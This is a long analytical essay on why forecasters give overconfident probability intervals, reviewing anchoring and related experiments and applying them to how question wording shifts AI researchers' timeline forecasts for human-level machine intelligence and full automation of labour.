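There are at least five plausible explanations, and all predict that 80% intervals will contain fewer than 80% of outcomes. Choosing between them requires finding cases where their predictions differ.

If anchoring is the cause, people should be overconfident when they choose values for given percentiles but too cautious when they give odds on values that someone else has chosen. Tversky and Kahneman found this pattern in their two groups. Anchoring is a harder explanation to apply to the economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, who gave probabilities for ready-made ranges and were still overconfident about growth in the longer term. However, these economists also give single best forecasts, which might serve as anchors.

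The finance chiefs' answers don't settle whether anchoring makes intervals too narrow. Their form asked for the 10th percentile before the expected return, yet outcomes fell below the interval about as often as above it. This is only weak evidence against anchoring, since an executive could easily have thought of her expected return before filling in the form. Block and Harper's experiments varied whether people stated a best guess, and the results don't favour a simple anchoring account.

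Yaniv and Foster (1995) proposed instead that people give narrow intervals because they want to be informative. In ordinary conversation, people prefer a precise answer that is slightly wrong to a vague one that is right, and they may carry this habit over to surveys. For example, "HLMI will arrive between 2027 and 2200" is very likely to be true if HLMI arrives at all, but it's useless to a colleague. If this explanation is right, a forecaster is more uncertain than her interval suggests, and she should make more cautious decisions than the interval would imply.

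Ben-David and colleagues found that finance chiefs who gave narrow intervals for the stock market also gave narrow intervals for their own firms' projects, and that their companies tended to invest more and carry more debt. They can't show that the narrow intervals caused this behaviour, but the pattern is mild evidence that these executives really were too sure, rather than merely trying to be helpful.

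A third possibility is that people think of a few examples and treat them as representative, as Juslin, Winman and Hansson (2007) argued. Suppose an executive remembers four past years of stock returns. If next year's return comes from the same distribution, it has a two in five chance of falling outside the range of those four, because each of the five years is equally likely to have the highest return and equally likely to have the lowest. With n remembered years, the range contains the next return with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1), so she would need to remember nine years for the range to be an 80% interval.

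If she sets her percentiles in proportion to the four cases, and possible outcomes are evenly spread, her intervals will contain the truth 60% as often as she states. Her 50% intervals will contain it 30% of the time, her 80% intervals 48% and her 90% intervals 54%. These figures are close to the laboratory results of 33%, 52% and under 50%, but four was a convenient choice, and real people may remember more or fewer cases.

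The small-sample account fits other data less well. A small sample gives the right answer on average to questions such as "How likely is a return above 10%?", because the share of remembered years above 10% is too high as often as it is too low. People should therefore be roughly calibrated when someone else supplies the value, but Tversky and Kahneman's second group was too cautious. The finance chiefs' intervals are also too narrow for samples of four. On a bell curve with the market's historical spread, four remembered years would produce 80% intervals averaging about 27 percentage points. The actual figure of 14.5 would require samples of about two years.

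People may also pay little attention to the stated probability. They may give a range that feels reasonable, and much the same range whether they are asked for a 50%, 80% or 90% interval. If that range contains the truth about 70% of the time, their 90% intervals will be too narrow, their 70% intervals about right and their 50% intervals too wide, which is the pattern Budescu and Du found. Consistent with this, Teigen and Jørgensen (2005) found that people were less overconfident when they could state their own confidence in an interval than when they had to give an interval for a set confidence level.

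Neglect of the stated probability explains why calibration gets worse as that probability rises, but not why the "reasonable" range is too small on difficult questions. So it can't explain why Alpert and Raiffa's 50% intervals were too narrow, or why Block and Harper's students did well when asked about bicycle wheels and badly when asked about Singapore.

The last explanation is that people reason inside a single model of the future. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that present methods will lead to HLMI and a 40% chance that it will need new ideas. She gives a 10% chance to a date after 2034 if present methods are enough, and a 90% chance if they aren't. Her overall chance of a date after 2034 should be 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 42%. If she answers as though present methods were certain to work, she will report 2034 as her 90th percentile, and her upper tail will be far too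 thin even though she made no mistake within that model.

*Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments that support a closely related idea. The paper distinguishes randomness in the world from a person's ignorance about it. For example, commuting times in Philadelphia vary between workers, and most people also don't know the typical time. A calibrated forecast for a randomly chosen worker has to be wide enough to account for both.

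In three experiments, Soll and colleagues asked people to divide probability among ranges for quantities such as commuting times, house prices and temperatures. They compared the spread of each person's probabilities with the real spread and with the spread the person would have needed to be calibrated. People got the real spread of outcomes roughly right. They also knew that their knowledge was poor, but added too little width to allow for it.

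Forecasters who ignore the uncertainty in their own best guess can give intervals that are much too narrow. Suppose outcomes have standard deviation s and a forecaster's guess at their centre has a typical error of e. The proper standard deviation for her intervals is √(s² + e²). If she uses s alone, her 80% intervals will contain 64% of outcomes when e equals s, and 43% when e is twice s. This would account for Block and Harper's result, because students know much less about the size of Singapore than about the height of a can.

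That explanation would not account for the finance chiefs. Their one-year intervals were about a third as wide as the market's ordinary variation, so they understated the randomness even before allowing for their own ignorance. Soll and colleagues' subjects may have had a better sense of commuting times and house prices than executives have of annual stock returns.

The explanation that forecasters reason inside one model fits the forecasts of technology and the economy better. A model that works well for the next few months may be badly wrong in two years, and the economists were overconfident at long range but not at short range. The wind experts' forecasts failed when costs began to fall at an unprecedented rate. The statistical models that beat the energy experts assumed that progress would continue much as before, and they too underestimated how far costs would fall.

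## Does a point estimate narrow the interval around it?

Anchoring on a best guess is easier to test than the other explanations, because experimenters can control whether people write down a guess before they give an interval. If anchoring makes intervals too narrow, writing the guess down should strengthen the anchor and narrow the intervals further. It may have no effect if everyone already makes a silent guess, but in neither case should it widen the intervals.

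In the main experiments, intervals either widened or stayed about the same. There is some evidence, though, that numbers from someone else can make people's estimates too concentrated.

### How a guess could produce a narrow range

Block and Harper illustrate the anchoring account with an example from Slovic, Kunreuther and White (1974), in which an imaginary person has to give a 98% interval for the number of foreign cars imported into the United States in 1968. She estimates that there were about 180 million Americans and one car for every three of them, which makes 60 million cars. A car lasts about ten years, so Americans must buy about six million new ones a year, or perhaps nine million because the number is growing. If a tenth of those are foreign, imports come to 900,000. She then adds and subtracts a few hundred thousand and reports a range of about 600,000 to 1,200,000.

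Every step was a guess, but her range doesn't reflect that. If the foreign share could have been from 5% to 20%, sales of nine million would mean between 450,000 and 1.8 million imports. That uncertainty alone justifies a range more than twice as wide as hers, and she hasn't yet considered how long cars last.

This explanation for narrow intervals is plausible, and many textbooks had repeated it before Block and Harper ran what they describe as its first direct test.

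### Writing down one's own guess

In Experiments 2 to 4, Block and Harper asked for 50% intervals for the familiar and unfamiliar quantities described earlier, such as the number of spokes on a bicycle wheel and the area of Singapore. Some participants gave only a lower and an upper value. Others wrote a point estimate first. A third group received another participant's point estimates, which they were told they could use or ignore. In Experiments 5 and 6, Block and Harper asked for 90% intervals and used only unfamiliar quantities.

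The table shows the hit rates for unfamiliar quantities. It leaves out the participants in Experiment 6 who also rated their own ability.

| Experiment | Stated probability | No guess | Own written guess | Another person's guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 34.6% | 46.1% | not tested |
| 3 | 50% | not tested | 41.7% | 26.8% |
| 4 | 50% | 35.0% | 46.7% | 32.9% |
| 5 | 90% | 34.5% | 43.8% | not tested |
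| 6 | 90% | 34.8% | 45.2% | 30.8% |

People who wrote down their own guess did better in every comparison, which is the opposite of what anchoring predicts. Each group had only 19 to 40 people, but the advantage over giving no guess is significant when Block and Harper combine the experiments (p < .001 for both the 50% and 90% intervals).

On familiar quantities, where people had little overconfidence, the hit rate of the 50% intervals also rose, from 50% to 58% in Experiment 2 and from 48% to 53% in Experiment 4. Neither 58% nor 53% is reliably above the ideal 50%, but a written guess may make people more cautious about everything, which would help only where their intervals were already too narrow.

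Writing down a best guess first corrected much more of the problem in the 50% intervals than in the 90% intervals. If width were the only problem, a hit rate of 35% would mean the 50% intervals were about two-thirds as wide as they should be, and a hit rate of 45% would mean they were about nine-tenths as wide. For 90% intervals, similar hit rates would mean about 28% and 35% of the proper width. So writing down a best guess first isn't enough to produce a usable 90th percentile.

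It is less clear how a written guess raises the hit rate. In the 90% experiments, people who wrote a guess gave wider intervals. In Experiment 5, the upper end of their intervals was typically 5.6 times the lower end, compared with 3.9 times for people who wrote no guess. In the 50% experiments, neither the width of the intervals nor the accuracy of their midpoints changed significantly. Block and Harper think slight improvements in both added up to a better hit rate.

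People also seem to build a range by dividing and multiplying their guess, instead of adding and subtracting a fixed amount as the imaginary car buff did. For 50% intervals on unfamiliar quantities in Experiments 2 to 4, the typical written guess was 2.1 times the lower end, and the upper end was 2.0 times the guess. Applied to the car buff's guess of 900,000 imports, those ratios give a 50% interval of about 430,000 to 1.8 million, and a higher-confidence interval would be wider still. If AI forecasters do the same with the number of years from now, a median of 2032 given in 2026 would have a range of 2029 to 2038.

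### Guessing silently

If the benefit came from thinking of a best guess, it shouldn't matter whether people write it down. Block and Harper checked this in Experiment 5 by telling another 40 people to guess the answer first and keep that guess in mind while adjusting it up and down. These instructions matched the anchoring process exactly. Their 90% intervals contained the truth 35.0% of the time, almost the same as the 34.5% for people who weren't told to do this.

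We would expect this if everyone makes a silent guess anyway, or if people ignored the instruction, since nobody can check whether they followed it. Either way, the 43.8% for written guesses needs another explanation, because the people who wrote their guesses down had the same starting point as those who guessed silently.

Block and Harper suggest that having to write a number makes people notice how little they know. In Experiment 6, half of the participants rated their ability to estimate each quantity on a scale from 1 to 10. Those who had just written their own guess rated themselves 3.5 on average, compared with 4.3 for people with no guess and 5.1 for people who had seen somebody else's. All these differences are statistically significant.

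The ratings support that explanation, but the hit rates fit it less well. If people benefit from noticing their ignorance, then rating their own ability ought to help too. Rating themselves led people to give wider intervals, but these didn't contain the truth significantly more often. Among people who made no guess, the upper end rose from 3.5 to 4.7 times the lower end, but the hit rate stayed at about 35% because the midpoints of the wider intervals happened to be further from the truth. Among people who rated themselves, a written guess raised the hit rate only from 34% to 40%. The sample is too small to show that the benefit shrank, but the mechanism remains a conjecture.

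### Guess first or guess last

Block and Harper varied whether people wrote a guess. When everyone gives both a guess and an interval, the order may matter. Some formal procedures for questioning experts ask for the lowest and highest values first, to keep people from anchoring on their best estimates.

In the third experiment of their paper on interval estimates, Soll and Klayman asked for the median before, between or after the lower and upper bounds, and the order did not affect hit rates. Overconfidence fell when they asked for the two bounds separately instead of for a single 80% interval. They suggest that each question prompts people to think of different evidence.

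Three later online experiments tested order again. They had 550 participants from Canada and the United States, after exclusions for careless or inconsistent answers. Each person estimated 18 percentages. Some were general knowledge, such as the percentage of an adult's bones in the head. Others were about the survey's own respondents, such as what percentage had petted a cat in the last three days, so that nobody could look them up.

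For every question, participants gave the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, their confidence that the truth lay between the two, and a best estimate. A randomly chosen group gave the best estimate first, and the rest gave it last. The order did not significantly affect the width of the intervals, how confident people were in them, or how often they contained the truth.

Because people chose their own confidence levels, the experimenters converted each interval to 80% confidence before comparing hit rates. They stretched or shrank it around the best estimate in proportion to the change in confidence. For example, if someone's best estimate was 40% and she was 60% sure of a range from 30% to 60%, her 80% interval would reach 80/60 times as far in each direction, from about 27% to 67%. The adjusted intervals contained the truth 65%, 67% and 62% of the time in the three experiments.

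That is a smaller shortfall than in most of the older studies, and some of it may come from the adjustment. On a bell curve, an 80% interval is about 1.52 times as wide as a 60% interval, not 1.33 times. A perfectly calibrated person who stated 60% confidence would therefore have an adjusted hit rate of about 74%, which is too low, while one who stated 90% would have a rate of about 86%, which is too high. This should not affect the comparison between the two orders, since both groups reported similar confidence.

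These experiments could easily have missed a small effect. In the third, 286 of the 545 participants failed an attention check. The answer slider also started at the lowest value for every question, so everyone began from the same supplied number, whatever the order. Still, if anchoring on one's own best estimate had a large effect, it should have been visible in at least one of the three experiments.

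The null result also fails to extend Block and Harper's finding, since giving a best estimate first did not widen intervals. This may be because the instructions showed all four questions in advance. People who gave their best estimate last knew from the start that they would have to commit to one, so perhaps they already had whatever benefit comes from doing so. The kind of question could also matter. People who know that the answer is a percentage between 0 and 100 have less ignorance to discover, and their estimates can't be off by a factor of six as easily as estimates of Singapore's area can.

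Most of these participants were students or members of the public answering questions they had probably never thought about. An AI researcher may have been giving the same date for HLMI in talks and interviews for years. She might be more strongly anchored to a date she has defended in public than to one she wrote down ten seconds ago. It's also possible that defending the date has taught her where it is weak. We can't determine which is more likely from experiments that used questions about bicycle spokes and cats.

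### Reading somebody else's guess

Supplied anchors influence where people put their intervals. In Block and Harper's Experiments 2 to 4, participants read another person's guess before giving a range, and the correlation between that guess and the midpoint of their range was about 0.4. In Experiment 6 it was 0.53. For people who saw no guess, the correlation between their midpoints and randomly chosen guesses was close to zero.

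It is much less clear that reading someone's guess makes the interval too narrow. In Experiment 4, the upper end of the interval for unfamiliar quantities was 2.8 times the lower end among people who had read a guess and 4.0 times among people who had not. The difference in width across all the quantities was just significant. But in Experiment 6 the ratios were 3.3 and 3.5, and for participants who rated their ability, both were 4.7. When Block and Harper combined the experiments, they found no reliable difference in width (p = .16) or in hit rate.

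In Experiment 3, the intervals of people who had read somebody else's guess captured the truth only 27% of the time, compared with 42% for the people who had written those guesses. Experiments 4 and 6 suggest that most of this gap arises because writing a guess helps, rather than because reading one hurts. Experiment 3 can't separate the two effects on its own because it had no group without a guess.

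Some narrowing would be justified. Another person's guess is evidence, unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, so someone who combines it sensibly with her own knowledge should become more certain. If the two guesses have independent errors, each with standard deviation s, the error of their average has standard deviation s/√2, so her interval should shrink to about 71% of its former width.

This justification depends on the errors being independent, though. If they have correlation r, the average has a standard deviation of s × √((1 + r)/2). With a correlation of 0.8, the interval should shrink only to 95% of its former width. Two people who have read the same forecasts and looked at the same charts probably have highly correlated errors, so their agreement should not reassure either of them much.

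### Anchors and whole distributions

An interval gives only two points on a forecaster's probability distribution. Holm, Samahita and colleagues (2024) tested how an anchor affects the whole distribution in *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions*. They asked 732 people online about past prices of hotel rooms in Rome. Some first had to say whether the average price was higher or lower than $134, others did the same for $546, and a control group saw neither number. Participants then either estimated the average price directly or built up a distribution of prices.

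Holm and colleagues did not predict whether the anchors would narrow or widen the spread, because either seemed possible. A number near the middle of what someone already believes might draw the distribution in around it, while a number far outside might widen the distribution by stretching it towards that number.

Both the low and the high anchor made people's distributions narrower than the control group's and made them lean towards the anchor. People who had seen $134 put more of their distribution at low prices and left a longer tail at high prices, while people who had seen $546 left a smaller tail at high prices.

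The anchors also shifted the averages, but the gap between the low-anchor and high-anchor groups was 2.4 times as large when people gave the average directly as when they built a distribution. One reason may be that the anchor, a single dollar figure, is more similar to a directly stated average than to a distribution. Building a distribution also takes more effort, which might make people rely less on the anchor. This is a modest argument for asking about several points on the curve in AI surveys, even if one only wants the median.

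The narrower distributions are the best evidence here that an anchor can thin the tails, but they don't measure quite the same thing as a forecaster's percentiles. Hotel prices, like the commuting times discussed earlier, differ from one another, so someone very unsure of the average price may still draw a narrow distribution. HLMI would arrive only once, so the spread in a forecaster's dates reflects only her uncertainty about that date. An anchor could therefore make people underestimate how much hotel prices vary without making them overestimate how much they know.

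*Anchoring and subjective belief distributions* (Holm, Samahita and colleagues, 2025), the published version, adds a second preregistered experiment, for a total of 1,467 participants, and concludes that anchors affect the shape of distributions as well as their average. It also compares two ways of entering answers. Inattentive participants produced spiky distributions when they had to type a number for each of many price ranges, and flat ones when they could click and drag. Inattention can therefore look like confidence or ignorance depending on the form, so when forecasts are collected in different ways, differences in their width may only reflect the forms used.

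Anchors seem to have more influence when people are less sure. In *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects*, Lee and Morewedge (2021) ran 11 preregistered experiments with 3,552 adults and found that anchoring effects increased with the size of the quantity being judged. They argue that larger quantities are harder to judge precisely, so a wider range of values seems plausible and the anchor can shift people's estimates further. If this carries over to dates, a published median should shift forecasts of HLMI, for which people consider anything from two years to a century, much more than forecasts of next month's best score on a test.

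### Published AI forecasts as anchors

Before giving their own forecasts, AI forecasters read the medians of earlier surveys and the dates given by well-known colleagues, and a forecasting website may show them the community's current forecast next to the answer box. The closest match in the experiments above is another participant's guess, which was real information of uncertain quality. Those experiments suggest that a forecaster's median will move towards the published one, but they don't show whether her interval will also become too narrow.

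Whether a point estimate narrows a forecaster's interval depends largely on what she takes the published forecast to be. Suppose her own forecast is a bell curve centred on 2032 with a standard deviation of four years, and the community's is equally wide but centred on 2040. She trusts the community as much as herself, so she moves her median to 2036.

If she treats the two forecasts as independent measurements of the same date, her standard deviation falls to 2.8 years and her 80% interval runs from about 2032 to 2040. If she thinks one of the forecasts is right but can't tell which, she should average their probabilities, which gives an 80% interval from about 2029 to 2043, about twice as wide. The median is the same in both cases, so someone who sees only her median can't tell whether the community forecast made her more or less certain.

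The second approach seems more sensible when forecasters disagree because they have different theories of AI progress. Ryan Greenblatt does something like this, since his distribution gets somewhat wider when he takes other people's views into account. An anchored forecaster would do neither calculation. She would shift her dates towards 2040 because she had seen that number, and she might well keep her old width or even reduce it.

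A number that everyone sees can also reduce the spread between forecasters. In Block and Harper's experiments, different people saw different guesses, so errors in the guesses partly cancelled out across the group. When a thousand researchers have all seen the same median, they all move towards the same number, and any error in it doesn't cancel out. If each of them moves 40% of the way towards it, the spread between their own medians shrinks to 60% of what it was, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

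This matters for arguments like Toby Ord's that expert disagreement should lead each of us to have a broad distribution. If experts agree partly because they have read each other's forecasts, their disagreement understates how uncertain they should be. Anyone who based her own tails on the spread of published medians would then make them too thin, even if she had not anchored on her own best guess.

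The text of a question can contain an anchor too. A question about the best score on a mathematics test at the end of next year will usually mention the current best score. If forecasters adjust too little from a current score of 30%, they will set all their percentiles too low, and the actual score will often be above their 90th percentile. This would shift the interval rather than narrow it, and it would affect every forecaster who answered the question. Removing the current score would be a poor remedy, because people who don't know it would make much worse forecasts.

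Laboratory studies leave the strength of these effects uncertain. In the research that Holm and colleagues review, anchoring remains robust after correction for publication bias. But in studies of what people are willing to pay, newer experiments have found smaller effects than the early ones, and effects also tend to be smaller when the anchor is openly random. A median from a survey of AI researchers isn't random, so people have a good reason to give it some weight. That makes a large influence more likely but also harder to call a mistake.

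A survey of AI researchers could test for anchoring by showing a published median to some respondents at random and comparing their percentiles with everyone else's. Earlier surveys have produced different results, so the organisers could vary the figure without deceiving anyone. They could show one group the 2060 from *Forecasting AI Progress* and another the 2040 to 2050 from Müller and Bostrom, each with its true source, and give a third group no figure. Differences in the medians would show how far people moved, and differences in the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles would show whether they had become more certain. The organisers could make both comparisons without waiting for HLMI to arrive.

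Such a survey could not show whether the narrower intervals were *too* narrow, since that depends on when HLMI arrives and how informative the published median is. But if medians from 2040 to 2060 all narrowed respondents' intervals by a similar amount, it would be hard to believe that they were responding to evidence. The organisers could add questions about milestones due within a year or two, whose outcomes would show whether the groups that saw a median were better or worse calibrated.

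### What anchoring still explains

Anchoring explains well why an outside number moves an estimate, although it may not work by the insufficient adjustment that Tversky and Kahneman described. Holm and colleagues list three rival mechanisms. The anchor may bring to mind facts that fit it or make other numbers seem larger or smaller by comparison, or people may take it as a hint from the experimenter about the answer. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust in a single direction away from an anchor, as they would under the original account.

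The effect on the tails depends on the mechanism. If an anchor of 2040 makes people think of reasons why HLMI might arrive around 2040, they will have fewer reasons in mind for 2028 or 2070, and their distributions should narrow. If the anchor only makes 2032 sound early, they may move every percentile a few years later and keep the same width. The narrower hotel-price distributions fit the first mechanism better.

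Self-generated anchors can explain the narrow intervals only if people guess silently and stay too close to that guess, which may still be true. Block and Harper's silent guessers were about as overconfident as people given no instructions, as this version predicts. These experiments can't rule it out, because no experimenter can be certain that a group hasn't guessed. They do count against the simpler claim that *stating* a best guess narrows the interval.

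The silent version also can't explain why writing down a guess helped Block and Harper's participants. A rival explanation, that people give narrow intervals because they want to be informative, might do better. *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, an essay co-written by Matthew Mandelkern, defends this view. Someone who has written "900,000 cars" has already given an informative answer, and may feel free to give a wide range around it. Someone who keeps her guess in her head, or reads another person's, has not yet told the experimenter anything. This would account for the difference between written and silent guesses, though Block and Harper did not test it.

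If silent anchoring causes the narrow intervals, deleting the best-guess question from an AI survey would not widen them, because respondents would still make the guess. Deleting the question could even narrow them slightly, if Block and Harper's result holds for AI researchers. Survey organisers have more control over the numbers they supply themselves, such as a previous survey's median in the introduction or an example date in the instructions.

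## How does question wording move forecasts of AI timelines?

Even a survey that shows respondents no earlier forecasts has to give them either years or probabilities to react to. In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, switching between years and probabilities changes the typical forecast of the time until HLMI by a factor of about two. Asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" changes it even more. Survey researchers call these changes framing effects.

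### Years or probabilities

The 2023 survey covered 39 tasks, several occupations and two descriptions of general human-level performance, and each person answered only some of the questions. AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent either fixed-probability or fixed-year questions throughout, to avoid confusion. For HLMI, the fixed-probability group gave the dates by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arrival, and the fixed-year group gave the chance of arrival within 10, 20 and 40 years. For most other milestones, the longest period was 50 years.

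No respondent answered both types of question, so the survey can't show whether any individual's answers would be inconsistent. But because respondents were randomly assigned, the two groups should hold much the same views, so a large gap between their answers must come from the questions.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reports the raw answers. He notes that taking the median year at each probability gives the same curve as taking the median probability at each year. If the wording made no difference, all six median answers for a milestone would therefore lie close to one rising curve. In this table, FAOL (full automation of labour) means that for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

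| Milestone | Median fixed-probability answers | Median fixed-year answers |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| FAOL | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

The fixed-year group's 10% and 50% dates for HLMI are 10 and 40 years away, twice as far as the other group's 5 and 20. The wording therefore affects how likely an early arrival looks. The fixed-year group gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, while a smooth curve through the other group's dates puts that chance at about 25%.

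The late tail is harder to compare. The fixed-probability group gave a 10% chance of HLMI taking more than 50 years. The fixed-year group gave a 50% chance of it taking more than 40 years and wasn't asked about any later year, so the date by which it would consider HLMI 90% likely could be 100 or 200 years away, or might not exist.

The late tail is easier to see with a milestone that researchers expect sooner, such as Adamczewski's example of machines being able to do the job of a retail salesperson. When the survey asked how likely this was by 2073, the median answer was 90%, but more than 85% of the fixed-probability group put their 90% date before 2073. The gap is similar in the middle of the distribution. The median fixed-year answer for 2043 was 50%, but about 85% of the fixed-probability group put their 50% date in 2043 or earlier.

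Fixed-year questions produce later forecasts than fixed-probability questions at every point where the two can be compared. The typical 10% date for HLMI is 10 years away in the fixed-year group and 5 in the other, and the typical 50% date is 40 years away against 20. The gap between the 10% and 50% dates is therefore twice as long in the fixed-year group, but in both groups the 50% date is four times as far away as the 10% date. On this evidence, the wording stretches the whole forecast in proportion, so its effect is little help in judging whether anyone's tails are too thin.

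The effect is also well established. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* puts the 50% date for HLMI 17 years away for fixed-probability respondents and 34 years away for fixed-year respondents, after curve fitting and pooling that change the figures a little. The 2016, 2019 and 2022 surveys had found the same pattern. *Forecasting AI Progress*, which is based on the 2019 survey, estimated that the fixed-probability wording made timelines 57% shorter. At that rate, a date 40 years away under the fixed-year wording would be about 17 years away under the fixed-probability wording.

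A difference of 17 years is larger than the widely noticed 13-year shift in the survey's combined HLMI date between 2022 and 2023. Wording can't explain that shift, because AI Impacts used both question types in both years. Even the later of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was sooner than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast. Wording therefore creates much more uncertainty about what date researchers expect than about whether their expectations have changed.

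Forecasts differ even more between people than between question wordings. When asked how likely HLMI was within 20 years, the middle 70% of the fixed-year group gave probabilities from 4% to 75%. Pooling a thousand answers averages out much of this disagreement, but it doesn't remove a shift that the wording causes across the whole group.

### What could cause the difference?

Anchoring is an obvious suspect, since one group receives years and the other receives probabilities. The raw answers allow some rough tests.

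If the fixed-probability answers reflect what researchers believe, a smooth curve through the dates in those answers implies what the fixed-year group should have answered. The last column gives the answers of someone who spreads her probability evenly over the four periods that the three years create (before the first year, between the first and second, and so on).

| Question | Implied by the fixed-probability dates | Actual median answer | Even spread |
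|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI within 10 years | about 25% | 10% | 25% |
| HLMI within 20 years | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| HLMI within 40 years | about 80% | 50% | 75% |
| FAOL within 10 years | about 0% | 0% | 25% |
| FAOL within 20 years | under 1% | 2% | 50% |
| FAOL within 50 years | about 20% | 10% | 75% |

Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people start from even odds and adjust too little. That would explain why the answer for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 40 years dropped from 80% to 50%, but not the ten-year answer, which fell from 25% to 10% when it should have risen towards 50%. The 50-year answer for full automation of labor (FAOL) also moved away from even odds.

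The years in the question could also be anchors. A respondent who sees "10, 20 and 50 years" might take them as a hint about when the milestone is likely, and move her own date towards them. For FAOL, all three years come before the fixed-probability group's typical 50% date of 70 years, so anchoring should have made the fixed-year group put FAOL closer than the fixed-probability group did, but they put it further away.

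The idea that respondents spread their probability evenly over the options doesn't explain the answers any better. People do this in other settings when they have little idea of the answer, which may well be true of AI researchers asked about the next half-century. But the typical respondent put 90% of her probability for FAOL in the period after the last year in the question. For HLMI, an even spread would have left the ten-year answer at about 25%.

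Respondents in the fixed-year group don't seem reluctant to give extreme probabilities. More than a quarter of them answered 100% for retail salespeople in 2073, and the median answer for FAOL within ten years was 0%. Reluctance is therefore a less likely explanation for why the group's median for retail salespeople in 2073 was only 90%. The 2% for FAOL within 20 years is slightly higher than the curve implies, which is consistent with reluctance, but a gap that small could easily come from the way the curve was extended below 10%.

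Respondents who think that a milestone may never arrive have trouble with fixed-probability questions, and some of them apparently entered enormous numbers. The mean answer for the 90% date of HLMI was about 457,000 years, while the median was 50 years. Perhaps others answered as if the milestone were certain to arrive, which would make the fixed-probability dates too early. But a modest chance of "never" barely changes the early percentiles, so ignoring it can't move a 10% date from ten years to five.

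All of these tests assume that the fixed-probability answers reflect true beliefs. If the fixed-year answers do instead, respondents believe there is a 10% chance of HLMI within 10 years and a 50% chance within 40. Fixed-probability respondents who started from a best guess of around 40 years and adjusted too little would then have given a 10% date more than 10 years away, but the date they gave was 5 years away. Anchoring on a best guess therefore doesn't explain the framing effect under this assumption either, although it could still be narrowing the intervals within each group.

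One kind of anchoring, in which respondents start from the present and adjust too little, predicts the right direction for HLMI throughout. A fixed-probability respondent starts at today's date and moves forward until a 10% chance seems reasonable. If she stops too soon, her date is too early. A fixed-year respondent starts at 0% and moves up. If she stops too soon, her probability is too low, which amounts to a date that is too late. The researchers' actual beliefs would then lie somewhere between the two sets of answers.

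This conjecture was made to fit the data, so the fit is not evidence for it. A survey could easily test it by asking some respondents to start at a distant year such as 2200 and work backwards until the chance of HLMI falls to 90%, then 50%, then 10%. If people stop too soon from any starting point, those dates should be later than the ones respondents reach by working forwards.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* says its authors don't know which wording is more accurate, and it gives the two equal weight. That is reasonable without grounds to prefer one. The published HLMI date of 2047 therefore falls between the two groups' dates of about 2040 and 2057, and asking the same researchers only fixed-probability questions would have produced a quite different headline date. Forecasts of milestones that AI has since reached could in principle show which wording did better.

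### Tasks and occupations

Respondents expect full automation of labor (FAOL) much later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, FAOL should come no later than HLMI, because achieving HLMI would also achieve FAOL. Yet in the fixed-probability group, the typical date for a 10% chance of FAOL is 40 years away, twice as far as the typical date for a 50% chance of HLMI (20 years).

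In the pooled 2023 results, HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and FAOL by 2116, a gap of 69 years. HLMI has come before FAOL in every round. For the 2016 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median forecasts gave FAOL a 10% chance within 50 years, 50% within 100 and 90% within 200. By 2023 the 90% date was half as far away, but the 10% date was just ten years closer. Since seven years had passed between the surveys, the 10% date had moved only about three years earlier on the calendar.

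*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* offers several possible reasons for the gap without choosing between them. One is that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. But the median fixed-year answers gave a 30% chance of HLMI within 20 years and a 2% chance of FAOL. If the two were the same event, respondents would have to think that a disruption severe enough to prevent it was more than 90% likely in those 20 years. A risk of disruption should also delay the 90% date most, yet that date differs least in proportion: FAOL's 100 years is twice HLMI's 50, while its 10% date of 40 years is eight times HLMI's 5.

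The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before reaching FAOL, respondents estimated when four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated, then named one that they thought would be among the last to be automated. They named jobs in computing and mathematics most often, 91 times. Someone who has just thought of a job that machines won't master for decades would find it hard to give full automation a 10% chance in five years. This explanation therefore predicts a large change in the early tail, which is where the proportional change is largest.

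If that is what happened, the later dates could reflect more careful thought. Respondents can easily read "every task" as "most of the tasks I can think of", and having to name a hard case corrects that. But the hard case could equally act as a self-generated anchor.

Respondents may also have misread FAOL as the date when employers actually replace people, although the question asks only about feasibility. A long adoption delay would add a similar number of years to every percentile. The typical FAOL and HLMI dates differ by 35, 50 and 50 years, which fits this explanation and the hard-case explanation about equally well. AI Impacts could separate the two by asking some respondents about FAOL without the list of occupations, because the list couldn't be the cause of a gap that remained without it.

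For now, anyone quoting the survey has to choose which date to report. Adamczewski finds that people have reported the HLMI result far more widely than the FAOL one, so the public mostly hears the earlier date. He prefers to combine the answers to both questions, which by his method gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103, but he is only moderately confident that this is an improvement. Combining them makes sense if both questions describe the same event and the difference in answers comes only from the wording. If many FAOL respondents were thinking about adoption, the combined curve mixes forecasts of two different things and its width has no clear meaning.

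The fourth round of the survey has the same gap. Researchers answered it in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives the 50% date as 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL. The survey team still isn't sure why the dates are 56 years apart. Portfolio gives only combined dates, so they don't show whether fixed-year questions still produce later forecasts than fixed-probability ones. It would be surprising if that effect had vanished, since three earlier rounds and the 2019 survey all found it, but this is an inference from those earlier surveys.

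### Three scenarios for 2030

Some surveys describe a few possible futures in words instead of using years or percentiles. Respondents don't have to produce a date, but they are limited to futures someone else chose, and that choice can also anchor their answers.

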